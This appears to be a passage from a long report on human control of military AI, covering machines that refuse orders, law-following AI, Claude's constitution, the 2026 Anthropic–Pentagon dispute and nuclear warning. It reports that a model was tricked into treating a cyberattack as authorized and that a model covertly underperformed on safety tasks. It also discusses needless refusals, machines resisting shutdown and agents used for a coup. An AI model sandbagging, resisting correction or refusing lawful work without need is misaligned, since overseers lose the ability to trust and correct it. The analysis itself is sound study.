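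Santoro answers the usual objection, that combat is too varied for any model, by arguing that a situation too unusual for a model with extensive data is also likely to defeat a tired person with seconds to think. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as a drift in the kinds of targets it selects, but would not second-guess each shot. Responsibility would extend to the people who designed, tested and bought the system, in proportion to their fault.

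This argument depends on the operator having no better information than the machine, and the two air defense accidents support that condition. On the Vincennes, people working from the computer's data did worse than the computer. In the Tornado's case, a headquarters with more information could have corrected the machine if the battery had been properly connected to that headquarters. An override is therefore most valuable when it uses information from outside the system, and a person who only watches the same screen adds little.

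Designing judgment into a system is also harder when the system keeps changing. Wood and Hamilton point out that militaries will want to retrain AI weapons on fresh battlefield data, and that even small changes in training can alter a model's behavior. Testing one version may take longer than building the next. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense companies so that review happens during development.

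Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues for keeping people in the decision. In 2009, Ramos was leading US Army Rangers in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, snipers and machine gunners all seemed to confirm an approaching enemy. Ramos authorized fire, which wounded two Rangers. Ramos believes that AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but should not have made the decision, because close combat requires judgments about intent that computers cannot make. The example supports both sides of the argument, because human judgment failed but it was immediately clear who was responsible.

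Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work in simpler settings, such as high altitude, the open ocean and structured airspace. This may be less true of air defense. The Tornado was flying home to a friendly base and Flight 655 was on a scheduled route, yet the people who shot them down took both for threats.

In *Reentering the Loop*, an earlier Lieber Institute essay, the law professor Eric Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp assume that fully autonomous weapons will prove lawful and will often outperform people, but they still want commanders to be able to take back the decision. They argue that without at least an off switch, a commander cannot be responsible for a weapon that goes wrong, just as nobody is responsible for unforeseeable weather. They expect automation bias to make people hesitate to use the switch, so armed forces would have to encourage its use.

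Jensen and Sharp would also punish people for unjustified interventions that make things worse, but not for reasonable ones that turn out badly. This could discourage operators from intervening, because someone who risks punishment for stopping the weapon, but not for letting it continue, has a good reason to leave it alone. To avoid this, armed forces would have to judge decisions not to intervene by the same standard.

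Burak Oktenli, also writing for the Modern War Institute, proposes that the machine itself enforce the commander's authority. A mechanism outside the AI, unaffected by the AI's inputs, would check whether the commander had authorized an action. Before a high-stakes strike, the weapon would wait a limited time for authorization and abort if none arrived. Low-risk actions, such as moving a sensor, would not need this approval.

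The separation helps because an enemy who fools the AI does not automatically fool the mechanism that holds its permissions. In November 2025, an AI company disclosed that attackers had tricked its model into treating a real cyberattack as an authorized exercise. Oktenli also wants the check to cover whole sequences of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can together cause serious harm.

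Aborting by default is sensible for a drone approaching a building but much riskier for a ship with 30 seconds before a missile hits, where inaction may kill the crew. The ship's commander has to authorize the weapon to fire before the attack begins.

### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal advance control directive, in which a commander would specify what an autonomous system may and may not do in future situations and would accept responsibility for the result. The idea comes from advance care directives, in which patients record which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

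The commander would first work with the system in trials and simulations. Engineers would slow down fast events, such as a missile defense engagement, so the commander could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as a months-long undersea patrol, so the commander could stay attentive. Experts would explain the likely outcomes. The commander would also have to plan for situations where the system might do nothing, such as when an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission would have to reveal itself to help people on a stranded boat.

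Devitt bases this on three conditions for moral responsibility: freedom to decide, knowledge of the circumstances and the capacity to act. Someone who is blamed without meeting these conditions is a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a complex system's failure as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The Patriot crew, with one minute and little outside information, came close to this. A commander with weeks to prepare would be in a much better position, unless the preparation became a formality.

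Devitt acknowledges that the medical precedent is discouraging. Extensive evidence shows that advance care directives often fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because illnesses change quickly and patients cannot foresee every choice. Devitt replies that engineers can restrict a machine to situations that the commander has planned for, and that a machine won't change its decisions. However, the enemy will still look for situations that the plan left out.

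Unlike a patient, who signs a directive about their own body, a commander would sign one that puts other people's lives at risk. Devitt answers that commanders have reason to take the task seriously because they risk prosecution and lasting psychological harm. But the people the weapon might kill still have not consented, so the directive needs outside limits that the commander cannot waive, such as the law of war.

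Aegis doctrine statements already work like short advance control directives, and so did the Patriot's classification criteria. The people who wrote the Patriot criteria had plenty of time, but they wrote them for missiles from all over the world rather than for the war in Iraq. An advance control directive would have to name the place, period and threats it covers, and lapse when any of them changed.

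## Machines that refuse orders

An advance control directive can specify what a commander has authorized a weapon to do, but the commander's order may be a crime. Human soldiers have a duty to refuse criminal orders, and engineers and lawyers have proposed ways to make machines refuse them too. These machines have to identify which orders to refuse, and someone has to decide whether a person can overrule a refusal.

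### The soldier's duty to disobey

The US Uniform Code of Military Justice punishes service members who disobey a lawful order. Courts-martial normally infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, so anyone who disobeys one risks punishment if they wrongly judged it unlawful. The inference does not apply to a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires service members to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) cites the manual to show that a soldier would have to disobey a president's order to assassinate a political rival. Obedience is not a defense in court if the soldier knew that the order was unlawful, or if a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known. The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal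 Court, has a similar test and treats any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity as manifestly unlawful.

Lieutenant William Calley defended himself after the 1968 My Lai massacre in Vietnam by saying that his captain had ordered the killings. A court-martial convicted him in 1971 of murdering at least 22 civilians. An ordinary person would have known that killing unresisting villagers was a crime, whatever the captain had said.

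Soldiers may refuse unlawful orders, but not orders that are merely foolish, dangerous or doubtfully legal. In 1995, the US Army specialist Michael New refused to wear United Nations insignia for a peacekeeping mission in Macedonia, arguing that the order was illegal. The military judge ruled that it was lawful, and the court-martial convicted him. Soldiers can also be punished for obeying an unlawful order.

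### Arkin's ethical governor

In the late 2000s, the roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an "ethical governor" for armed robots, with funding from the US Army. He named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon, and it withholds fire unless the attack passes every check:

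1. The governor turns sensor data into statements about the target, such as what it is and where it is.
2. It compares the attack with prohibitions from the law of war and the rules of engagement. Breaking a single one blocks the attack.
3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as a mission order that covers this kind of target. A target that is merely permissible isn't enough.
4. It estimates the harm to civilians and their property, and looks for a weapon and aiming point that would keep this harm proportionate to the military purpose. If none would, it withholds fire.

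In one simulation, based on an incident in Afghanistan in 2006, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery. They were lawful targets, but the rules protected the cemetery, so the governor blocked the attack.

A human operator can override the governor in either direction. The operator can easily stop an attack that the governor has allowed. To fire when the governor has refused, the operator must first see which rule the attack would break and then explicitly accept responsibility for it. The governor is therefore a soft protection, since the added burden on the operator is moral and legal rather than physical.

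The override is useful when the commander has better information, such as knowing that a building on the protected list is no longer a hospital. But the governor depends on its first step being correct, so it would not have saved the British Tornado if that step had relied on the Patriot computer's mistaken classification.

### Deciding whether to accept a command

Household and service robots receive a wider range of orders, and most of their reasons for refusing have nothing to do with the law. The roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz proposed in 2015 that a robot run through a series of tests before it accepts a command. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, list five:

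1. **Knowledge:** Does the robot know how to do it?
2. **Capacity:** Is the robot physically able to do it?
3. **Priority and timing:** Can the robot do it now, given its other goals?
4. **Role and obligation:** Does the robot's social role oblige it to do this for this person?
5. **Permissibility:** Would doing it violate a norm?

The tests help the robot explain a refusal, because it can cite the failed test as the reason. In a demonstration by Briggs and Scheutz, a small humanoid robot refused to walk off the edge of a table until the person promised to catch it. It also refused to switch off its obstacle detection for someone who lacked the authority to order it. The promise changed the robot's assessment of the danger, which is sensible if the person is honest. However, anyone who knows that a promise will work can make one and let the robot fall.

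These tests apply to one command at a time. Reuth Mirsky and Peter Stone proposed a model in 2021, based on the guide dog, that also considers where a command is leading. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes its five steps, which a guide robot might follow like this:

1. **Global objectives:** The robot has a standing goal of keeping its handler safe.
2. **Local objectives:** It works out what the handler wants now, such as to reach a pharmacy.
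3. **Plan recognition:** It infers how the handler intends to get there. The order to turn left suggests a particular route.
4. **Consistency check:** It compares the plan with both sets of objectives. The turn is safe, but the route leads to a crossing that the handler cannot manage.
5. **Mediation:** It suggests another route, asks a question or, if necessary, overrides the order.

Checking the plan lets the robot object while there is still time to talk. If it considered only the next step, it would not object until the curb. But checking the plan also requires the robot to guess what the handler is thinking, and it may guess wrong. For example, it might object to a crossing when the handler plans to meet a friend before reaching it.

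Mirsky uses "disobedience" for much more than refusal. A guide dog refuses when it stands still, but it briefly takes over when it pulls its handler around an obstacle. Mirsky also gives the example of a grammar checker that corrects a serious error in a legal document after the user has dismissed the suggestion. This takeover is worrying because the user may have chosen the wording on purpose and might not notice the change. A good argument for letting a machine refuse an order is not enough to justify letting it take over in this way.

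Mirsky recommends studying disobedience in settings where the person and the machine share goals before moving to areas such as law enforcement. The earlier game models of disobedience mostly assume shared goals. Someone who gives a criminal order does not have the same goals as a machine designed to obey the law, so refusing the order no longer helps that person.

### Which refusals a user may overrule

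Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a machine should always give reasons for refusing and that people should be able to overrule some refusals. Their answer depends on the reason:

| Reason for refusing | Can the user overrule it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No | Making a sandwich in a house with no food |
| It endangers the user | Yes | A risky operation that the surgeon thinks necessary |
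| It endangers others or the surroundings | No | An industrial robot working near other people |
| It endangers the machine | In an emergency | Driving a robot taxi off the road |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes | An illegal U-turn |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency | Cleaning a spill that another robot is due to clean |

The rule about danger to others rests on consent, which the workers near an industrial robot have not given. The rule about danger to the user is less settled. Slavkovik and colleagues say at one point that a blind person should not be able to force a robot guide dog into the path of a car, but their table lets users overrule refusals made for the users' own safety. The difference may be that a surgeon understands the risk, while a person who cannot see the car does not.

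The most contestable answer concerns illegal acts. Slavkovik and colleagues regard machines as tools that extend a person's will, so a person should be able to make one break a norm if they understand the violation and accept liability for it. In their example, a passenger trying to reach a hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. This seems reasonable because the street may be empty, the delay could cost a life, and a court can fine the passenger afterward. If the turn would endanger another driver, the machine can still refuse on safety grounds.

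Another of their examples, an assistant that refuses to write phishing emails, fits the rule badly. These emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money, are illegal and unethical but not physically dangerous, so according to the table the user could overrule the refusal. But like the workers beside the industrial robot, the people who would lose their savings have not consented.

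Accepting liability does little for these victims. A penalty *F* deters someone who would gain *G* and has a probability *q* of being caught only if

*qF* > *G*

Suppose a phishing campaign would earn $100,000 and the chance of being caught is 5%. The penalty would have to exceed $2 million to deter it, and a criminal who expects never to pay could still agree to it. Military law doesn't allow responsibility to be transferred this way either, so a soldier must refuse to shoot prisoners even if an officer offers to take the blame. A better table would divide illegal acts by who bears the harm. Users could overrule a refusal when they are the main people at risk, but not when serious harm would fall on others.

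### Law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues propose a stricter rule for AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer for someone else. An agent should be loyal to the person it works for, but only within the law. It should refuse illegal orders and should not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They call such systems "law-following AI", and agents that break the law whenever it benefits their user "AI henchmen".

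The idea has a precedent in the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) quotes its central assumption, that human agents "maintain an independent obligation to follow the law". An employee who commits fraud for an employer is still guilty of fraud. O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons with rights of their own.

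The case for machines that refuse orders is strongest in government. In one scenario, set in 2032, a president trailing in the polls secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill the opposing candidate. The agents hack the candidate's self-driving bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers would have had several reasons to refuse, including conscience and the fear of prison. An AI agent can't be imprisoned, and if its only aim is to serve the president, it will avoid crimes only when they might get the president into trouble.

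In a more ordinary example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. US law lets the prisoner sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the agent is not a legal person and the state may be immune. Since this makes punishment after the event less effective, O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it.

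The proposal for law-following AI does not require perfect obedience to every law. Central parts of criminal and constitutional law matter most, and an agent might sometimes take an action it considers only possibly illegal. More than 40 scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. According to O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, few participants disputed that the threat of lawsuits would restrain government AI agents less than it restrains human officials. Some worried, however, that giving AI systems duties would draw attention away from the companies that build them.

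### Refusing to help someone seize power

A would-be dictator needs soldiers, police officers and officials to cooperate, and some of them may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this possibility of refusal as an important safeguard against tyranny, one that loyal AI workers would weaken. Askell and Carlsmith make the same argument in *Claude's Constitution*, the document in which the AI company Anthropic describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. They ask Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have always needed, and to refuse to help with them "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself".

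A simple model shows what changes when machines replace people. Suppose that a coup needs *n* people and each refuses independently with probability *r*. The chance that all of them cooperate is

P(all cooperate) = (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If 100 people each have a 3% chance of refusing an order and decide independently, the chance that they all cooperate is about 5%. If 100 copies of one AI model each have the same 3% chance of refusing but all decide alike, the chance that they all cooperate is 97%. Human refusals are not fully independent, since soldiers watch what their comrades do, but people still differ from one another much more than copies of a model do.

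The same feature can also make the safeguard stronger. If training raises the model's chance of refusing to 99%, the plot has a 1% chance of getting all its workers. Protection then depends on how well one company trained one model, instead of on many separate consciences. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that current training methods cannot guarantee the result, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not always behave as the constitution intends.

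Claude's constitution absolutely forbids helping with the most severe and flagrant attempts to seize power. In less obvious cases, Claude is meant to consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the people involved to account, and whether they are acting openly. These questions go beyond the law because a government could legalize its own seizure of power, and a model that followed only the law might then help.

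### When the machine misjudges an order

A careful conspirator would not openly order an agent to murder a senator, because such an order is easy to judge. The conspirator might instead ask one agent to find the bus's route, another to test its steering software for weaknesses, and a third to send a command to a vehicle on what it believes is a closed track. None of the agents would recognize the assassination plot. People can be deceived this way too, but they can ask colleagues what the work is for.

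Legal knowledge is a smaller obstacle than it was. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82% of the time, but the models tested recalled the rules correctly only 59% of the time. By spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 was earning several A-plus grades on law school exams. But machines can't look up the answers to some legal questions. For example, there is no agreed way to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack. Many crimes also depend on intent, which *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) describes as hard to apply to AI systems. The paper adds that some acts are harmless when a person does them but damaging when an AI system does them at great speed or scale, so an agent could follow existing laws and still cause harm.

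As with automatic braking, false interventions will outnumber correct ones if the danger is rare. If 1 order in 10,000 is unlawful, a machine that refuses every unlawful order and 1% of lawful ones will refuse about 100 lawful orders for each unlawful one. The scholars at the Cambridge workshop discussed this problem in combat, where a weapon that refuses to attack a lawful target may leave allied soldiers undefended.

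The soldier's rule deals with this problem by requiring refusal only when an order is manifestly illegal. A machine could use the same standard, which would prevent most needless refusals but allow crimes that were not obvious. That trade is reasonable for most military orders, since other people can still question a doubtful order before or after the machine receives it, but it is less reasonable if machines have replaced all those people.

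Enemies can also make a lawful order look illegal. A force that knows an opponent's drones will not attack hospitals can paint a red cross on an ammunition depot, or send false data showing children inside. The same trick may fool some human soldiers and not others, but if it fools one drone, it will probably fool every drone with the same software. Claude's constitution similarly warns that people may deceive the model to trigger a harmful intervention.

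The risk of enemy deception is a good reason to limit machines to refusing orders. If a drone can only refuse, an enemy who tricks it can disable it but cannot turn it against its own side. Refusing can still be deadly if the drone was protecting someone, so a unit that depends on such a machine needs another way to defend itself.

### Who writes the refusal rule

A rule about which orders machines must refuse gives power to whoever writes it. For this reason, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to base such rules on the law rather than on a company's own values. Voters can change the law through their representatives, and courts can settle disputes about what it means. O'Keefe and colleagues cite the 2024 controversy over Google's Gemini, which refused to draw a white couple but drew couples of other races. If AI agents do much of a government's work, a company that chooses their values could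 block policies that voters had lawfully approved.

If an agent refuses illegal orders, someone must still decide what the law means. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the agent predict how a court would rule, leaving aside the possibility of bribed judges or a presidential pardon. But many limits on the executive branch never reach a court. The president can also issue legal interpretations that bind the rest of the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. In the assassination scenario, the president could obtain a secret opinion that the killing is lawful. Requiring the agent to accept that opinion would remove the protection, but allowing the agent to reject it would let it overrule an elected president's reading of the law. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open.

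Judges could also become too powerful. If one district judge's ruling changed the behavior of every law-following agent in the country, that judge's mistakes would affect all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving such disputes to panels of randomly chosen judges, which would make an eccentric ruling less likely and a sympathetic judge harder to pick.

Companies meanwhile write their own rules. Claude's constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models but says that some specialized models do not fully fit it. In 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute over the limits the company places on military customers. Public rules at least let customers and voters see what a machine will refuse and argue about it, a check on the company's power that secret rules would remove.

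### Open refusal, quiet failure and resistance

A machine that refuses openly leaves the chain of command intact. The commander can withdraw the order, give it to someone else or correct a misunderstanding. Investigators can later find out what the order was. If the machine was wrong, its designers can fix it.

A machine that pretends to obey while doing the work badly removes all these options. The commander may rely on a task that nobody has done. The crew of Lion Air 610 similarly lacked vital information when they fought a system they did not know existed. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had covertly underperformed on some safety research tasks. Even when a machine has a good reason not to help, nobody can check that reason if it hides the failure.

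Claude's constitution rules out this kind of concealment. It asks Claude to act as a "transparent conscientious objector", in a passage thezvi quotes in the blog post *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may keep its reasons to itself but must make clear that it is not helping, or not helping fully. Slavkovik and colleagues would require the reasons too. Giving reasons makes a mistaken refusal easier to correct, but it can also help a dishonest user work out which false story to try next. A sensible compromise would be to give the user a brief reason and keep a fuller record for someone with authority to review it.

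Resistance goes further than either kind of refusal. A machine resists if it sabotages the people giving the order, locks them out or prevents them from switching it off. The constitution lets Claude decline to act but asks it not to undermine people with proper authority who want to stop it, even when Claude is confident that it is right. The constitution accepts that this rule could occasionally have a terrible result, such as failing to prevent another party's attack with a biological weapon. The argument for the rule is that a model with bad values or false beliefs might be equally confident. People can usually restart a good machine they stopped by mistake, but they cannot correct a bad one that has learned to prevent them from stopping it.

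An open refusal can still do harm if it comes too late. The constitution compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation beforehand rather than stop halfway through. If an armed drone refuses its target before takeoff, the commander has time to reconsider or send someone else. If it refuses only when ground troops are advancing under its protection, those troops may be killed. Engineers should therefore have the machine check an order as soon as it arrives, and check it again only if the facts change.

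## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026

The company that sells an AI system can use the contract to forbid some military uses, even if the model itself never refuses a request. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, designated Anthropic a risk to national security because of two such limits on Claude.

### The contract and its two limits

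US intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 they got Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, and that July the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

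Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model. Claude Gov recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not use the score to block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The limits were therefore neither hard nor soft protection, since nothing in the software resisted a user who crossed them.

In fall 2025, the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform and asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that all its contracts for AI services include similar wording.

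### The deadline and the ban

Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that the company is both dangerous and indispensable.

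Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon and some other agencies had six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. A judge later wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that, under these orders, the National Endowment for the Arts could not have used Claude to design its website, and a company with a Claude chatbot for customer service could not have been a defense contractor.

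Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. It rested on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here". That week, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

### Two courts, two results

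Parloff, writing in the legal publication Lawfare, explains that Anthropic filed two suits on March 9 because Hegseth had used two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked all three measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had not given it a chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the statute in her case covers covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement about contract terms.

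The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the other statute, a 2018 law on supply chain security. In April it declined to suspend the designation, although it described Anthropic's refusal as the "impetus" for the designation in its order, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges were reluctant to manage the military's AI purchases "during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

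On September 25, the same court upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude in its systems was a security risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words indicate which threats the law was meant to address. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

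Unless a higher court changes either decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the government cannot enforce Trump's ban at other agencies or Hegseth's ban on unrelated business with Anthropic. Neither decision depended on whether the two limits were wise.

### The Pentagon's argument

Michael's memo accused Anthropic of demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the two limits. Still, if the company granted an exception by telephone, it would have a say in that decision. A ship's captain with 30 seconds before a missile hits cannot wait for a supplier to answer, and the person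 who answers is outside the chain of command.

The memo also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". If true, this would have been the strongest reason for the designation, but Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The government did not dispute this, and its lawyers later argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it.

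However, the argument about interrupted operations doesn't depend on a remote switch. Suppose a base wants to use Claude in a system that automatically shoots down drone swarms while a person watches. The phrase "lethal autonomous warfare" doesn't settle whether this is allowed, and a contractor's lawyers might hold up the system while they decide. By then, commanders may have built their plans around it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty, which arises when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

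The Pentagon's other argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elected Anthropic's executives. Hegseth wrote that the fate of the armed forces belongs to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". If every supplier set its own limits, what the military may do would depend partly on whose software it had bought. For a similar reason, O'Keefe and colleagues prefer to base an AI agent's refusals on law rather than on a company's values.

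But "lawful" is a weaker limit than it sounds when the executive branch interprets the law for itself. The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic prohibited. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said it had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". On that account, accepting the limits would have changed little for the military at the time. The Pentagon objected mainly to a private company setting them.

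### Anthropic's argument

Amodei accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that Anthropic knew how its models fail, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. In an email to Michael, he wrote that the limits were based on the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not on doubts about the Pentagon's expertise.

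A manufacturer often knows things about its product that the customer does not. The 737 MAX accidents show what can happen when the operator lacks that knowledge. But Anthropic could have warned the Pentagon and left the decision to it, since the Pentagon has its own review process for autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09. A prohibition goes further because it applies even if the customer reads the warning and decides to proceed. The best argument for a prohibition is that the people an unreliable weapon might kill have not agreed to the risk.

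The reliability argument weakens as models improve. It also matters less for surveillance, although Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The company's main concern was that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An analyst who spent one minute on the records of each of about 340 million Americans would need some 2,800 working years, and lawmakers have never had to forbid a search that impractical. More capable models make such a search easier, so this argument grows stronger as models improve.

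Anthropic also argued that a seller is free to decline a sale. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth himself had said there were many.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within a day of the ban. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes wording, added on March 2, that bars the Pentagon from using the company's tools for domestic surveillance of US persons, including surveillance with personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. These surveillance terms are at least as specific as Anthropic's own prohibition.

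CDO Magazine's *OpenAI Announces Safety-First AI Pact with US Department of War* (2026) reports that OpenAI also barred the Pentagon from using its technology to direct autonomous weapons independently. AI Spectrum India's *OpenAI Signs Guardrailed AI Deployment Agreement with U.S. Department of War* adds that the models run only in the cloud, not on computers inside a weapon. A drone that has lost its radio link therefore cannot use them, but a connected drone still could, so the contract has to cover that case.

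The Pentagon accepted these limits from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for similar ones, and the reason is not obvious. Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, said that the Pentagon's contracts refer to "certain existing legal authorities" and to safety mechanisms that both sides agreed on, and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise.

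If Lewin is right, the main difference is who can change the limits. A contract that ties its limits to existing law and policy may let the government loosen them by changing the policy, and the Pentagon is already revising its directive on autonomous weapons. Anthropic's limits would have stayed until Anthropic agreed to drop them. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press published, though he was describing a competitor's deal just after losing his own.

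### Refusing a sale, refusing an order and knowing in advance

The dispute mixed up constraints that work differently:

| Constraint | What happens when a user crosses it | How a commander can learn of it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the contract | The software still works, but the user breaks the terms | By reading the contract |
| Refusal by the model | The model does not do the task | By testing, which can miss cases |
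| Shutdown by the supplier | The tool stops working | By checking whether the supplier has access |

Almost everyone agreed that a company may refuse a sale. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, and Thayer accepts that a company may "decline its business". They disagreed about what the government may do in response. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, points out that the Pentagon could have let the relationship end through ordinary procurement but instead invoked a rarely used law. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least ten times the value of its Pentagon agreement. Few companies could afford to refuse at that price. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the D.C. Circuit's decision exposes other firms to punishment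 for refusing Pentagon demands.

A limit that appears after the buyer has come to depend on a product is much closer to a veto than one the buyer knew about before the sale, when it could still go elsewhere. Anthropic's two limits had been in the military terms from the beginning, and the Pentagon wanted to change them.

The contract could not settle the separate question of whether a fielded model may refuse an order. The Pentagon could have won the wording it wanted and still received a model that refused some orders. The only refusals Lin's ruling describes happened in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency to make the model suitable for its work. Permission for "all lawful uses" would not have prevented those refusals, because the agency's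 work was presumably lawful already. A model might also carry out a task that its contract forbids.

The government's lawyers told the California district court that Anthropic might secretly change a model's behavior before delivery "regardless of DoW's contractual rights". The court took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing.

Commanders need to know in advance what a model will refuse, and the Pentagon was better able to find this out than its memo suggested. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test a new Claude model with prompts that imitate real tasks before the Pentagon approves it. The model then stays the same until another replaces it, so hidden updates do not make the test results out of date.

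Testing still can't rule out refusals during an operation. By the same 3/*n* estimate used for Honeywell's automatic recovery system, a model that refuses none of 3,000 test prompts could refuse 1 in 1,000, so an operation that sends it 20,000 prompts could get 20 refusals. The estimate holds only if the test prompts resemble those in the operation, and war produces unusual requests. It also doesn't account for deliberate tampering, since a saboteur would choose a trigger that testers were unlikely to try.

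These are problems with every supplier's models. The government conceded in California that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it offered no evidence that its own testing was inadequate. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that two of the three judges in Washington suggested that AI's unpredictability, together with the Pentagon's distrust of Anthropic, was reason enough to exclude the company. But unpredictability would be just as much a reason to exclude OpenAI, so the case against Anthropic in particular depended on distrust.

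A contract could narrow the gap by requiring the supplier to disclose every type of refusal it knows of and to let military planners test a model with their own prompts before relying on it. Commanders would need this information whichever side had won the argument over lawful use.

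## Nuclear warning and the decision to launch

Pentagon policy lets some conventional weapons fire without a person's approval, but only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. Machines still detect a possible attack, carry the president's order to the crews and keep the weapons locked. If they indicate incoming missiles, the president has only minutes to decide whether to believe the warning.

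### From the satellites to the launch crews

Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, follows a US launch from the first warning to the crews who would carry out the order:

1. Satellites detect the heat of missile engines almost immediately, and the data go automatically to command centers in Colorado, Nebraska and the Pentagon.
2. Warning teams judge whether the attack is real. Ground radars, which track the missiles themselves, can pick them up about ten minutes after launch.
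3. If the threat looks credible, officers bring the president into a conference with military and civilian advisers.
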